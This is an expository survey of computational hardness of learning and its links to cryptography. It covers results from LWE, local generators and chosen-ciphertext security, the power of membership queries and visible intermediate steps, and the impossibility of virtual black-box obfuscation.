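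The public key in Regev's scheme is a list of LWE equations, and the private key is their common secret. The sender encrypts a 0 by adding up a random subset of the equations, and encrypts a 1 by also adding half the modulus, rounded down, to the right-hand side of the sum. With the modulus 17 and the secret (3, 5), suppose the sum has the coefficients (4, 9) and the right-hand side 7. Alice uses the secret to compute 7 − (3 × 4 + 5 × 9) = −50. This is next to −51, a multiple of 17, so the message is 0. If the sender had added 8, the result would have been −42, about halfway between the multiples −51 and −34, and the message would have been 1.

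Decryption therefore outputs 1 when T is more than 4 away from every multiple of 17. For this secret, T always lies between −128 and 16, so only the nine multiples from −119 to 17 matter. The condition for −51 is (T + 51)² > 16, and the message is 1 if all nine such conditions hold.

With the ciphertext written in binary, T is a weighted sum of input bits, with weights determined by the secret. The square of T involves products of pairs of bits, so the nine conditions are not yet halfspaces. Klivans and Sherstov added the product of each pair as a new input bit, the same step used when learning quadratic formulas by elimination. Each condition then becomes a halfspace in the longer input. They also padded the input with irrelevant bits to make the number of halfspaces small compared with the number of input bits n. The result holds for n^ε halfspaces for any fixed ε above zero, such as the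 tenth root of n.

An efficient learner for these intersections would solve LWE and so, by a theorem of Regev's, would give a quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. Because the theorem covers every lattice, an algorithm that solves even a modest share of random instances would also solve the worst ones. Someone who draws a key at random therefore need not worry that most keys are easy to break. Klivans and Sherstov point out that factoring has no comparable guarantee.

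Researchers have since greatly reduced the number of halfspaces needed to prove hardness. According to Vardi, *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) shows that intersections of slightly more than log log N halfspaces are hard to learn when the inputs are N real numbers, under a lattice assumption of subexponential strength. Tiegel also notes that nobody has found an efficient learner for the intersection of just two halfspaces, or shown that there is none.

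This method does not carry over directly to DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs. Klivans and Sherstov showed that when some bits of a ciphertext are fixed, decryption computes the parity of the others. Polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parities of many bits, and a polynomial-size DNF formula is such a circuit with two layers.

### DNF formulas from local generators

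Amit Daniely and several co-authors used a different method to prove a hardness result for learning DNF formulas. They started from problems in which each piece of public data depends on only a few secret bits. A *local pseudorandom generator* is one example. It has a secret seed of, say, 1,000 bits and a public collection of random lists, each naming five positions in the seed. For each list, the generator applies the same fixed rule to the five bits at those positions. The rule might add the first three bits and the product of the last two, modulo 2. They assume that the outputs look like coin tosses even to someone who has all the lists.

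This is already a learning problem in which the input is a list of positions, the label is the generator's output for that list, and the seed determines the hidden function. A learner that could predict the labels of new lists could be used to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, with the same test as before.

The last step is to write the hidden function as a DNF formula, which is an OR of ANDs. Each of the five positions on a list becomes a block of 1,000 input bits, with a single 1 marking the position, so an input has 5,000 bits. To check that the seed has a 1 at the third position on the list, the formula checks that the third block has no 1 in any place where the seed has a 0. This check is an AND of negated input bits. Checking all five positions against one pattern of seed bits is a longer AND. The rule outputs 1 on 16 of the 32 possible patterns, so the hidden function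 is an OR of only 16 ANDs.

Longer outputs need rules that read more than five bits, and so more ANDs. The resulting theorem, which Vardi credits to his 2021 paper with Daniely, therefore covers DNF formulas in which the number of ANDs grows with the input, however slowly. In 2016, Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had proved a similar result for formulas with slightly more than log N ANDs, by assuming instead that random constraint problems are hard to refute. A random formula with many more constraints than variables almost certainly has no solution. *Refuting* it means certifying this with a method that never rejects a formula that has a solution. A learner would help because it can find the rule behind labels that come from a real solution, whereas no rule predicts random labels on fresh examples better than chance.

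*On Learning vs. Refutation* shows that a class has an efficient learner exactly when some efficient algorithm, called a refuter, can distinguish labels that come from the class from independent random bits. The refuter has to work for every distribution of inputs. Counting the labels equal to 1 is therefore not enough for the half-pseudorandom function, whose label is 1 when the first input bit is 1 and is otherwise pseudorandom. Counting detects the function's structure when inputs come from both halves, but it doesn't help predict the pseudorandom labels, and it fails when all inputs come from the pseudorandom half. The proof turns a refuter into a rule that predicts labels slightly better than guessing, then combines many such rules, each trained with extra weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

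The weak point of these results is their assumptions. Cryptographers have studied random constraint problems and local generators less than LWE, and Vardi describes continuing efforts to prove similar results from better-tested assumptions.

### Juntas and decision trees from LWE

Juntas and small decision trees are simpler still. In November 2026, Vardi proved that if LWE is hard enough, neither class has an efficient learner, proper or improper. (GPT-6 Astra helped him develop the results.) In 2010, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson had shown that juntas on about log N of N bits have no efficient learner, but they had to introduce two new assumptions.

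The proof begins with an attacker, Eve, who encrypts random bits with Regev's scheme and uses the ciphertexts as inputs and the bits as labels. Decryption reads every number in the ciphertext, so it is not yet a junta, a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. Vardi solves this by replacing the ciphertext with tables of every result the secret key could produce from it.

For the ciphertext with coefficients (4, 9), right-hand side 7 and modulus 17, Eve writes one table of 4a modulo 17 for every possible secret number a from 0 to 16, and a second table of 9a modulo 17. She can do this without knowing the secret. Alice, whose secret is (3, 5), reads entry 3 of the first table, which is 12, and entry 5 of the second, which is 11. Their sum is 6 modulo 17. Alice subtracts it from 7, gets 1, and decrypts to 0 as before. At five bits per number, the input now has 175 bits, and decryption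 reads 15 of them. Which 15 depends only on the secret, so the hidden function is a junta.

Eve can shorten the list of relevant bits by making the tables larger. If she treats the two coefficients as one block, she needs a single table with an entry for each of the 289 possible secrets. The input grows to 1,450 bits, but decryption reads only ten of them. She can shorten the list further by rounding off the less significant bits of each entry. With suitable parameters, this doesn't change the decrypted bit, because the errors are small enough that the final number falls within an eighth of the modulus of its target.

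The labels in this construction are all correct. The noise that defeats elimination is inside the ciphertexts, and decryption removes it.

To break LWE, a distinguisher uses the equations it has to judge as a public key. It makes training examples with this key, runs the junta learner on them, then encrypts one more random bit and checks whether the learner's rule recovers it. If the equations are genuine, the rule is usually right. If their right-hand sides are random, the new ciphertext carries almost no information about the bit, so any rule is right about half the time. This holds however many examples the learner has used, because the distinguisher made them all from the same public key. Vardi needs this because his learners may use enormous numbers of examples.

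### How few bits are enough?

Because of the tables, ordinary hardness of LWE is not enough for this proof. To make decryption read very few bits, Eve has to write inputs whose length N is close to exponential in the number n of secret numbers. Writing even one example then takes far more than polynomial time in n, so LWE must resist attackers who have that much time.

Vardi uses two versions of the assumption. The weaker one fixes an exponent β between ½ and 1, and holds that no algorithm running in time 2^O(n^β) distinguishes LWE equations from random ones with an advantage above one tenth. The stronger one excludes every algorithm whose running time is 2^o(n), which means that its exponent grows more slowly than n. The number of relevant bits that suffices for hardness depends on which version holds:

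| Assumption on LWE | Relevant bits that make juntas on N bits hard to learn |
|---|---|
| No algorithm in time 2^O(n^β), with β = 2/3 | on the order of √(log N) × (log log N)² |
| No algorithm in time 2^O(n^β), with β = 3/4 | on the order of (log N)^(1/3) × (log log N)² |
| No algorithm in time 2^o(n) | anything that grows faster than log log N × log log log N |

A junta on κ bits is also a decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves, so each line of the table also applies to decision trees. Since κ can grow more slowly than log N, the number of leaves can grow more slowly than any fixed power of N. Such a junta is also an OR of at most 2^κ ANDs, so Regev's scheme leads to a hardness result for DNF formulas after all. With the tables, decryption reads so few bits that a DNF formula of polynomial size can compute even their parity.

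Under the stronger assumption, Vardi's lower bound also comes close to the running time of the best known algorithms, which take N^O(log N) time for juntas on log N bits and for trees with N leaves. His theorem rules out any learner whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than log N divided by (log log N)², so any improvement could reduce the exponent by at most a factor of about (log log N)².

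These results are asymptotic, so they give little assurance to someone hiding data of a particular size. With about a million input bits, log N is 20 and (log log N)² is nearly 19, so the bound on the exponent, which is their ratio, is about 1, ignoring constants. The construction also quickly becomes unwieldy. With n = 512 and a modulus of 262,144, even the smallest tables make each input 2.4 billion bits long, and before rounding, decryption reads 9,234 of those bits. That rule is sparse, but a junta on log N bits would read only 31.

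Vardi leaves open whether juntas are hard to learn on uniformly random inputs. Answering this would matter more for ordinary data than closing the gap in the exponent. It is also unknown whether juntas become hard to learn as soon as the number of relevant bits grows at all.

### The weakest assumption that will do

The hardness of RSA, the hardness of LWE and the security of local generators are specific assumptions, and any one could be false while the others hold. Pseudorandom functions require only that some one-way function exists. Hiding a keyed rule from a learner requires at least this assumption, because without one-way functions every such rule is learnable on average.

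To see why, consider the function that takes a 128-bit key and 9,330 random inputs and outputs those inputs with their labels under that key. It is easy to compute, so if there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs by finding a key that fits all the examples. That algorithm is a learner even if it doesn't find the original key, because by the counting bound for 2^128 candidates, with probability at least 0.99 every key that fits has an error of at most 0.01.

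Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin connected learning to cryptography in 1990, and Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton sharpened the connection in 1993. *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2025) summarizes the result as an equivalence: efficient PAC learning is possible on average exactly when attackers can break private-key cryptography. "On average" means that an efficient process draws both the hidden function and the inputs at random, as an obfuscator would. An efficient learner could therefore find the rule in any such data if and only if one-way functions do not exist, in which case no private-key encryption with short keys would be secure.

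The weaker assumption that P ≠ NP is often enough to prove that learning is hard when the learner must output a rule of a particular form, such as an OR of three ANDs. For improper learners, which may output rules of other forms, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found serious obstacles to such a proof in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008). The most obvious approach would turn each logical formula into a source of labelled examples, so that a small circuit fits the labels if and only if the formula has a solution. They showed that a proof of this kind would make the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes built on NP, collapse to its second level, which complexity theorists consider implausible.

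Other proofs could make more use of the learner, for example by running the rule it returns. Applebaum and colleagues showed that if such a proof uses the learner in only a fixed number of rounds, it would turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function, which would be a major breakthrough. The proof must generate labelled examples from random bits. If there are no one-way functions, an algorithm can take an input x, find random bits that would have generated it, and read off the label that goes with them. This algorithm predicts the labels, so it can replace the learner.

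These results leave open whether P ≠ NP is enough to make learning hard, but they show that the usual methods won't prove it. Goldberg and Kabanets are more optimistic. They point out that the obstacle applies only to proofs that use a single reduction for every polynomial size the learner's rules might have, so a separate reduction for each size would avoid it. They also show that one form of NP-hardness of learning is equivalent to *witness encryption*, which encrypts a message using a puzzle so that anyone with a solution can read it.

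One direction of this equivalence reuses Eve's argument. We lock random bits with a given puzzle, then use the locked messages as inputs and the bits as labels. If the puzzle has a solution, a small circuit containing it predicts every label, but if there is no solution, no efficient rule does noticeably better than guessing. Telling these two cases apart is therefore as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. Indistinguishability obfuscation for all programs would provide witness encryption, so anyone who expects such obfuscation to be possible should also expect learning to be NP-hard in this sense.

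### Counting examples as well as time

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) avoided the obstacle in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* by limiting the number of examples. They define a hidden function for each logical formula φ with n variables. They take the first solution of φ in alphabetical order, or a row of zeros if there is none, and encode it with an error-correcting code, so that anyone with a mostly correct copy can recover the whole. The function's input is a formula and a position. If the formula is φ, the label is the bit at that position in the encoding. Otherwise, the label is 0.

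One informative example reveals the formula φ, and a learner with unlimited time can then solve it and predict everything. With a number of examples proportional to n, a fast learner can collect enough of the encoded solution to decode it without solving φ. Between these extremes, the learner has the formula but too few bits of its solution to decode it. Blanc and colleagues prove that if some NP problems have no efficient randomized algorithm, no efficient learner succeeds with about log n examples.

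The proof shows how to solve φ with a learner that needs few examples. The solver can generate the inputs but not their labels, so it tries every combination of labels. With log n examples there are only n combinations, but with many more examples there would be too many to try. For each combination, the solver runs the learner, decodes its predictions into a candidate solution, and checks whether this satisfies φ. If φ has a solution, the correct combination leads to one.

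Under the stronger assumption that NP problems take exponential time, a learner given some small fraction of n examples needs exponential time, but a constant multiple of that number makes the problem easy. This would protect hidden data only while the owner limits how many examples anyone can collect. The assumption also guarantees only that some formulas are hard, not that a randomly chosen one is.

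### How much noise would hide the rest?

Most hidden functions are only partly predictable. Suppose that every rule in some class gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. Impagliazzo's *hardcore lemma* of 1995 shows that in every such case, the errors are essentially in the same places for all the rules, rather than scattered so that each rule fails on different inputs.

*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) gives a version of Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma in which one of two things must be true for any error level δ. Either a weighted vote among a limited number of rules from the class gets at least a share 1 − δ of the labels right, or there is a *hardcore set*, containing at least a share 2δ of the inputs, on which no rule in the class does noticeably better than a coin toss. Strictly, the lemma gives a weighting of the inputs, which one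 can often convert into a set. Impagliazzo's original version guaranteed only a share δ, and Thomas Holenstein improved this to 2δ in 2005.

The half-pseudorandom function shows where the factor of two comes from. If a class of efficient rules is fixed before the key is drawn, the best rule in it has an error of about 25 per cent. The hardcore set is the half of the inputs that begin with 0. Every rule in the class is wrong half the time on this set, so a hardcore set of size 2δ produces an overall error of δ.

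Gopalan and colleagues describe the same fact in terms of noise. A *masking channel* leaves the inputs unchanged and flips each label with a probability that may depend on the input, so that no rule in the class can distinguish the labels from coin tosses. For the half-pseudorandom function, the channel that flips the fewest labels replaces the labels of inputs that begin with 1 with coin tosses and leaves the other labels unchanged. This flips half of the labels on half of the inputs, or a quarter of all labels. A fully pseudorandom function needs no flips, while a function that the class can predict perfectly needs every label flipped with probability one half.

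The noise rate gives a lower bound on the error. Every rule is wrong on about half of the masked labels. The channel changed only a quarter of the labels, so every rule must be wrong on at least about a quarter of the original ones. In general, if a channel with average noise ½ − δ hides the labels, every rule in the class has an error of at least about δ. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the best channel makes this bound tight, provided that one measures the predictor's error and the channel's noise in matching ways and allows weighted combinations of rules. Finding the best predictor and finding the least noise that hides the labels are dual optimization problems.

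This version extends to labels with more than two values, where hiding can require a surprising amount of noise. If ten labels are possible but only two occur, each half the time and independently of the input, a channel must also hide the absence of the other eight, so it can keep the original label only a fifth of the time. The paper also proves that a single channel can be nearly optimal for many measures of error at once.

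The result gives the least noise needed to publish data while hiding the rule behind them, but only against the chosen class. Suppose the hidden function is a parity of 50 bits and the class consists of parities of at most three bits. No rule in the class predicts the labels better than chance, so the minimum noise is zero, yet Gaussian elimination still recovers the secret from the published data. The class can also be too large. A small circuit with the key built in computes a pseudorandom function perfectly, so the function is not hard for the class of all small circuits. The hardcore lemma covers only whether a good rule exists in the class, not how much computation it takes to find one.

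## What changes when the learner can ask questions or see intermediate steps

A learner that can make *membership queries*, which request the labels of inputs it chooses, can be far more powerful than one that has to take random examples. Servedio notes that Valiant's 1984 paper already considered sources of information other than random examples. Some functions that seem well hidden in a published table can be learned with a few thousand queries, while others can't be learned even with as many queries as any fast learner could make.

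### Recovering a noisy parity with 10,200 queries

Suppose a secret parity is defined on 100 bits and noise flips each answer independently with probability 10 per cent. To find out whether position i is in the secret, the learner picks a random input x, flips bit i in a copy, and queries both. Without noise, the two labels differ exactly when position i is in the secret, because the other bits contribute the same amount to both. For example, if the secret positions are the first and third of four, 1011 has label 0. Flipping the third bit changes the label to 1, but flipping the second leaves it at 0.

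With noise, the comparison is wrong when exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. The learner repeats the comparison with 51 random pairs and takes the majority result, which is wrong about one time in ten million. Doing this for all 100 positions takes 10,200 queries, and the chance of any mistake in the recovered secret is about one in 100,000. At a noise rate of one quarter, using 251 pairs per position keeps the chance of failure below 1 per cent. This takes 50,200 queries, whereas the block method needs on the order of 10^16 random examples.

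Random examples can't replace pairs of inputs chosen to differ in exactly one position, because the chance that two random 100-bit inputs differ this way is about 8 in 10^29.

Repeatedly querying the input whose only 1 is at position i works if the noise is fresh each time, but not if the errors are permanent, as in a stored table with a tenth of its entries wrong. Comparing random pairs of inputs that differ only at position i still works, even if an opponent chose which entries to corrupt. Each input in a pair is uniformly random on its own, so it has a one in ten chance of landing on a wrong entry, and the comparison is wrong at most 20 per cent of the time.

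By the same reasoning, comparing pairs of labels can fail once a quarter of the table is wrong. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin removed this limit in 1989 with an algorithm that works whenever the table agrees with the parity on noticeably more than half of the inputs. The learner picks, say, thirteen random inputs and tries all 8,192 ways of guessing their correct labels. Because a parity's label for a sum of inputs is the sum of their labels, the right guess also gives the correct labels of all 8,191 sums of these inputs. The learner then queries each sum only with bit i flipped, so at most one label in each comparison can be wrong. Even if 40 per cent of the table is wrong, this recovers a 100-bit secret at least 70 per cent of the time, and the learner can repeat it with new inputs.

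Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour extended the idea to functions written as weighted sums of several parities. Their algorithm finds all the parities with large weights. It divides the parities into those that include the first bit and those that don't, estimates the total squared weight of each group, and discards any group whose total is too small. It then divides the remaining groups by the second bit, and so on. The squared weights add up to 1, so at most 100 groups at any stage can have a total of 0.01 or more. To estimate a group's total, the learner compares inputs that differ only in the first few bits, which again requires queries.

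Lange and Qiao (2026) report in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that a learner with membership queries can learn small decision trees on uniformly random inputs in polynomial time, while learners that use only averages over random examples need n^Ω(log n) time. For juntas, which are functions that depend on only k of the n input bits, learning takes 2^O(k) times a polynomial in n with queries, and n^Ω(k) with only those averages.

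A junta with 10 relevant bits out of 1,000 and no noise shows how much queries help. The learner draws pairs of random inputs that agree on the relevant bits it has already found, until the two labels differ. It then does a binary search over the bits where the two inputs differ, which finds a new relevant bit after about ten queries. Finding all ten bits and filling in the table of 1,024 labels takes at most about 22,000 queries on average. Without queries, the simple search has 2.6 × 10^23 sets of positions to check.

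### Turning circuit lower bounds into learners

Complexity theorists prove lower bounds by showing that circuits of some type must be very large to compute a certain function. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed that most of these proofs contain an efficient test on truth tables, which list a function's labels on all inputs. The test rejects the table of every function that has a small circuit of that type, but accepts a good share of random tables. They called such a test a *natural property* and used it to show that small circuits of that type cannot compute pseudorandom functions.

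Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs*, turned these tests into learners. They used a construction by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson to assemble values of the hidden function f into a table much shorter than f's own. Testing f's full table would be little use, because the table of a function on 100 bits has 2^100 entries and the learner already knows that f has a small circuit.

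To make a table of 1,024 labels, the learner draws a random seed of about 10,000 bits and chooses 1,024 sets of 100 seed positions, with at most ten positions in common between any two sets. The j-th label is the value of f on the seed bits in the j-th set. If f has a small circuit, so does the function with this table, because a circuit can select the right seed bits and then apply f. The test therefore rejects the table. (The actual table has to be long enough for the lower bound to apply.)

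The learner now uses the test to predict f on a new input x. It picks one of the 1,024 sets at random, places x in those seed positions, and fills the other positions with random bits. Each earlier label in the table depends on at most ten bits of x, so the learner can find all the possible values of these labels beforehand with at most about a million queries to f. It fills in the later labels with coin tosses, guesses the label of x, and runs the test. If the test rejects the table, the learner keeps its guess; otherwise it reverses the guess. The test rejects genuine tables more often than random ones, so on average the prediction is right slightly more than half the time.

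To get from there to an accurate rule, the learner applies the whole procedure to a harder function built from many copies of f. Even a weak predictor for that function can be converted into a strong one for f, partly by using Goldreich and Levin's algorithm. Carmosino and colleagues call this a "play-to-lose" argument because the learner builds a pseudorandom generator that is certain to fail.

Their method learns circuits with a fixed number of layers, built from AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that count modulo a prime. It was the first known learner for this class, and it runs in quasi-polynomial time when inputs are uniformly random. In general, stronger lower bounds give faster learners, and a suitable lower bound against circuits of exponential size would give a polynomial-time learner. In *Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs*, Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues extended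 the method to functions that such circuits only approximate, provided the test also rejects functions close to the class.

Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam noted that, conversely, a learner can be turned into a test. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, small circuits can approximate only a vanishing share of all functions, so a learner that outputs small circuits must fail on almost every random function. Checking whether the learner succeeds therefore serves as a test.

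The method does not carry over to learners that only have random examples. Karchmer points out in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023) that Nisan's exponential lower bound for majority votes over halfspaces comes with a natural property. If such a bound always gave a learner that works from random examples under any distribution, the learner for these majority votes would break the lattice assumptions behind Klivans and Sherstov's result. Karchmer did use Nisan's argument to obtain efficient learners for some randomly chosen functions, such as a majority vote over a random selection from a fixed list of halfspaces.

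### Functions that resist queries

Pseudorandom functions are, by definition, secure even against a distinguisher that chooses its inputs, so the argument that turns a learner into a distinguisher also covers learners that make queries. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) credits Valiant with this argument for general circuits and examines which simpler classes are hard to learn even with queries.

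A learner that can ask questions can learn the functions Kearns and Valiant built from RSA, so their hardness results do not show that learning stays hard with queries. Each function takes a list of numbers, multiplies those that the private key selects, and outputs whether the product is odd. Eve can submit a list of ones with a single 2 in it instead of a list of repeated squares. The product is 2 if the key has a 1 at that position and 1 otherwise, so the answer reveals that bit of the key. She can read off a 2,048-bit private key with 2,048 queries.

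Kearns and Valiant also proved that finite automata are hard to learn from random examples, but a learner that can make queries learns them efficiently. Angluin and Kharitonov point out that this learner must be free to query any string. Under cryptographic assumptions, automata become hard to learn again if the learner may only query strings from a restricted set. An owner who refuses to answer malformed requests can therefore restore the protection that unrestricted queries would remove.

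To show that learning can be hard even with unrestricted membership queries, Angluin and Kharitonov used encryption that is secure against *chosen-ciphertext attack*. In this attack, Eve can obtain decryptions of any ciphertexts before she receives the one she has to break. She can use these decryptions to answer a learner's membership queries about the decryption function. As before, she can make labelled examples with the public key and give the learner the ciphertext she has to break as the input to predict. An efficient learner with queries would therefore let her break the scheme.

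Moni Naor and Moti Yung had recently constructed such a scheme. Combined with Kearns and Valiant's method of simplifying decryption, and under the same assumptions about RSA and factoring, it implies that Boolean formulas, threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, and intersections of finite automata can't be learned efficiently even with queries. This holds even for formulas in which each variable appears at most three times, although queries do allow efficient learning if each variable appears only once.

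A second construction uses digital signatures to make queries useless. The owner extends each input x with a signature on x and a step-by-step record of the calculation that verifies the signature. The new function outputs 1 only if the original function does and the signature is valid. Random examples come with valid signatures, but a learner querying a new x would have to forge one to get any answer other than 0. Because the record includes every step, an AND of small ORs can check it.

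Angluin and Kharitonov used this to prove that, if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, queries essentially do not help in learning such formulas, or DNF formulas, under arbitrary distributions. If either class can be learned efficiently with queries, it can also be learned efficiently without them. Unlike in the encryption argument, the learner cannot generate realistic inputs itself, because it cannot sign them.

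Queries also stop helping when the learner can assume nothing about its data. In *agnostic* learning, no rule in the class has to fit the labels exactly, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule. *On the Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* proves that if an agnostic learner with queries works for every distribution of inputs, then some agnostic learner does so without queries. Queries can still help when the learner only has to work for a specific distribution.

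Lange and Qiao found that queries also add little when the learner has to check its assumption about the inputs and may decline to output a rule if the assumption is false. In their proof, they assign every input a random label, answer the learner's queries with those labels, and keep only the examples whose true labels match. If the true labels are random too, the remaining inputs are still typical, so the learner must output a rule, but the rule predicts no better than chance. If the true labels follow a rule in the class, that rule fits all the remaining examples, so the learner must either predict well or decline. The learner's behaviour therefore reveals whether the original data have structure, without anyone querying the hidden function.

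### Seeing the steps of a computation

Intermediate results can reveal as much as queries. Suppose the owner of the 100-bit parity publishes random examples and, with each one, the running total modulo 2 after each input bit. When the input has a 1 at position i, the total changes there if and only if position i is in the secret. If each published total is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, comparing two neighbouring totals gives the wrong result 18 per cent of the time, the same error rate as for a pair of queries. With 150 random examples, nearly every position has at least 51 useful comparisons, so the learner can recover the secret without making any queries.

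In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) proved that seeing intermediate steps can make a hard learning problem easy. They studied functions that apply one rule repeatedly to a string of bits. The rule takes a weighted sum of the last d bits and appends a 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and a 0 otherwise. After T steps, the last bit is the label. The term "chain of thought" comes from language models, which also write out intermediate steps one symbol at a time.

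For example, suppose the rule reads the last three bits with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1. Starting from 110, it appends 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the label after four steps is 0. A learner that sees these steps knows the rule's input and output at each one. If the unknown weights are a, b and c and the threshold is t, it learns that a + b ≥ t, a + c < t and b ≥ t. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy many such inequalities in polynomial time. A learner that sees only the starting bits and the label doesn't know which bits the rule read after the first step, and T steps allow 2^(T−1) possible sequences of hidden bits.

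A number of examples on the order of d² is enough to determine the answer, with or without the intermediate steps. But Joshi and colleagues proved that if threshold circuits with some fixed number of layers are hard to learn, then no learner is efficient without the steps, even if its output can take any form. Kearns and Valiant derived that assumption from the hardness of RSA.

The proof shows that a repeated threshold rule can simulate any such circuit by computing one gate at a time. The rule uses the same weights at every step, so the construction pads the input with extra bits to line up the right weights with each gate. An efficient learner for the repeated rule would therefore also learn the circuits. The problem becomes easy when the learner sees the written steps, because they show what the individual gates output.

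### Correct steps from several sources

Seeing the intermediate steps helps much less if they come from sources that compute the same function in different ways. Joshi, Magen and colleagues proved in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (April 2026) that learning can become hard again even if every step is correct and every source reaches the right label.

Their first construction uses two sources, and the learner knows which one wrote each set of steps. It starts with Regev's decryption function, illustrated here by the earlier example with modulus 17. Like Klivans and Sherstov's intersection, the first source checks that the number T is not within 4 of any of the nine relevant multiples of 17, and outputs 1 if all nine checks succeed. The second source checks the nine gaps between multiples, such as the one from −46 to −39, and outputs 1 if T lies in any of them.

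The two sources reveal different things:

| Value of T | Label | Steps of the first source | Steps of the second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | a single 0, which shows that T is close to −51 | nine 0s |
| −42 | 1 | nine 1s | a single 1, which shows that T is between −46 and −39 |

The proof lets the first source supply steps only when the label is 1, and the second only when it is 0. The learner then receives only rows of identical bits, which it could have produced from the label alone. Eve can make such data with the public key, so an efficient learner would break the encryption. To complete the proof, Joshi, Magen and colleagues designed a repeated threshold rule whose written steps contain only the results of these checks, some zeros and the label.

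A learner can still fit a separate rule to each source and produce two candidate sets of steps for a new input. One of the two will usually be right, but the learner can't tell which. If it could easily predict from the input which source would have supplied the steps, it could choose the right rule and the problem would be easy.

The second construction chooses a source at random for each example and doesn't tell the learner which one. All the sources use the method based on gaps, but each starts listing the gaps at a different point and wraps around. When the label is 1, the single 1 is therefore equally likely to appear in any of the nine places. When the label is 0, all the steps are 0. Eve can again imitate the data by writing a 1 in a random place whenever the label is 1. But if someone sorted the examples by source, linear programming could learn the function from any one source's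 examples.

Both theorems assume either that certain worst-case lattice problems take exponential time even on a quantum computer, or that suitable local pseudorandom generators exist. The second theorem also requires the number of sources to grow slowly with the size of the problem, although the paper conjectures that two are enough. Like many of the other results, these constructions use specially designed inputs, so they don't show that ordinary collections of worked solutions are hard to learn from. But mixed sources are common in practice. For example, the training set MathInstruct combines 13 collections of worked mathematics problems, some with solutions in prose and others with programs.

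The learner can overcome this difficulty if it can choose the inputs for which it sees steps. In each round, it requests a small batch of solutions from a single source, though an opponent may choose a different source each round. The learner uses the batch to fit a rule that gets at least three quarters of its labelled examples right. It then gives more weight to the examples the rule got wrong and uses the new weights to draw the next batch. A weighted vote among the rules eventually reaches any desired accuracy, and the number of solutions needed from any one source doesn't depend on that accuracy. The first construction fails here because a source must provide steps for whatever inputs the learner picks, including those where the steps are informative.

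Anyone designing an obfuscation scheme has to judge it against everything it lets an observer see or ask. An observer who has only a fixed table of labels can't make queries or see intermediate steps. A service that labels inputs on request allows queries, and it may also reveal intermediate steps through partial results or error messages. An observer who has the program itself can run it on any input and record every intermediate value, so an obfuscated program has to keep its secret from someone who can do both.

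## What can be learned from the text of an obfuscated program

An obfuscated program must still give the right outputs, so anyone who holds it can run any learning algorithm that uses membership queries. For example, the code cannot hide a parity function, however confusing it is. An obfuscator can therefore protect only functions that are hard to learn from queries.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues point out in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012) that learnable functions are, in a trivial sense, the easiest to obfuscate. The owner runs the learner on the function and publishes the program it returns. That program reveals only what anyone could learn by querying the function, which in this case is the whole function.

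Learning has to mean exact learning here, because a program can contain a secret even when its outputs are easy to predict. For example, if a program outputs 1 on a single 128-bit password and 0 on every other input, a learner that always predicts 0 is wrong on only one input in 3.4 × 10^38, yet no feasible number of queries will find the password.

### An ideal that no obfuscator can meet

Ideally, the text of an obfuscated program would be no more use than a locked box that runs the program on request. Barak and colleagues call this the *virtual black box* property. Take any efficient attacker A who reads the obfuscated program O(P) and outputs one bit. There must be an efficient simulator S that can only query P and that outputs 1 almost as often, so that the difference

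|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]|

shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the program's size.

The definition considers only attackers that output a single bit, because allowing longer outputs would make it trivially impossible to meet. An attacker could output the obfuscated program itself, which is a working copy of the function. If the function is unlearnable, nobody can produce such a copy from queries.

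In 1976, Diffie and Hellman suggested that a "one-way compiler" could turn a private-key encryption program into incomprehensible code, which its owner could then publish as a public key. Barak and colleagues later proved that no obfuscator has the virtual black box property for all programs.

Their proof uses two small programs, which we can call the vault and the tester. Both contain the same two random 128-bit strings, α and β. The vault returns β on input α and all zeros on every other input. The tester takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

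Someone who has the text of both programs can learn one bit, which is whether the vault is real or a dummy that always returns zeros. They give the vault to the tester, which outputs 1 if the vault is real and 0 if it is a dummy. This works however well the programs are obfuscated, because obfuscation doesn't change their behavior. Someone who can only query the two programs can't learn this bit, because a billion queries to the vault have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of including α, and the tester outputs 0 for any program that doesn't return β on α.

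The vault and the tester can be combined into a single program, with an extra input bit that selects which one runs. The proof is harder for circuits, because their inputs have a fixed length and the combined circuit is too long to be its own input. Barak and colleagues solve this with an encryption scheme that lets the attacker process the vault one gate at a time. The scheme requires a one-way function, but an efficient obfuscator of this kind would itself provide one, so the proof that no such obfuscator exists doesn't depend on unproven assumptions.

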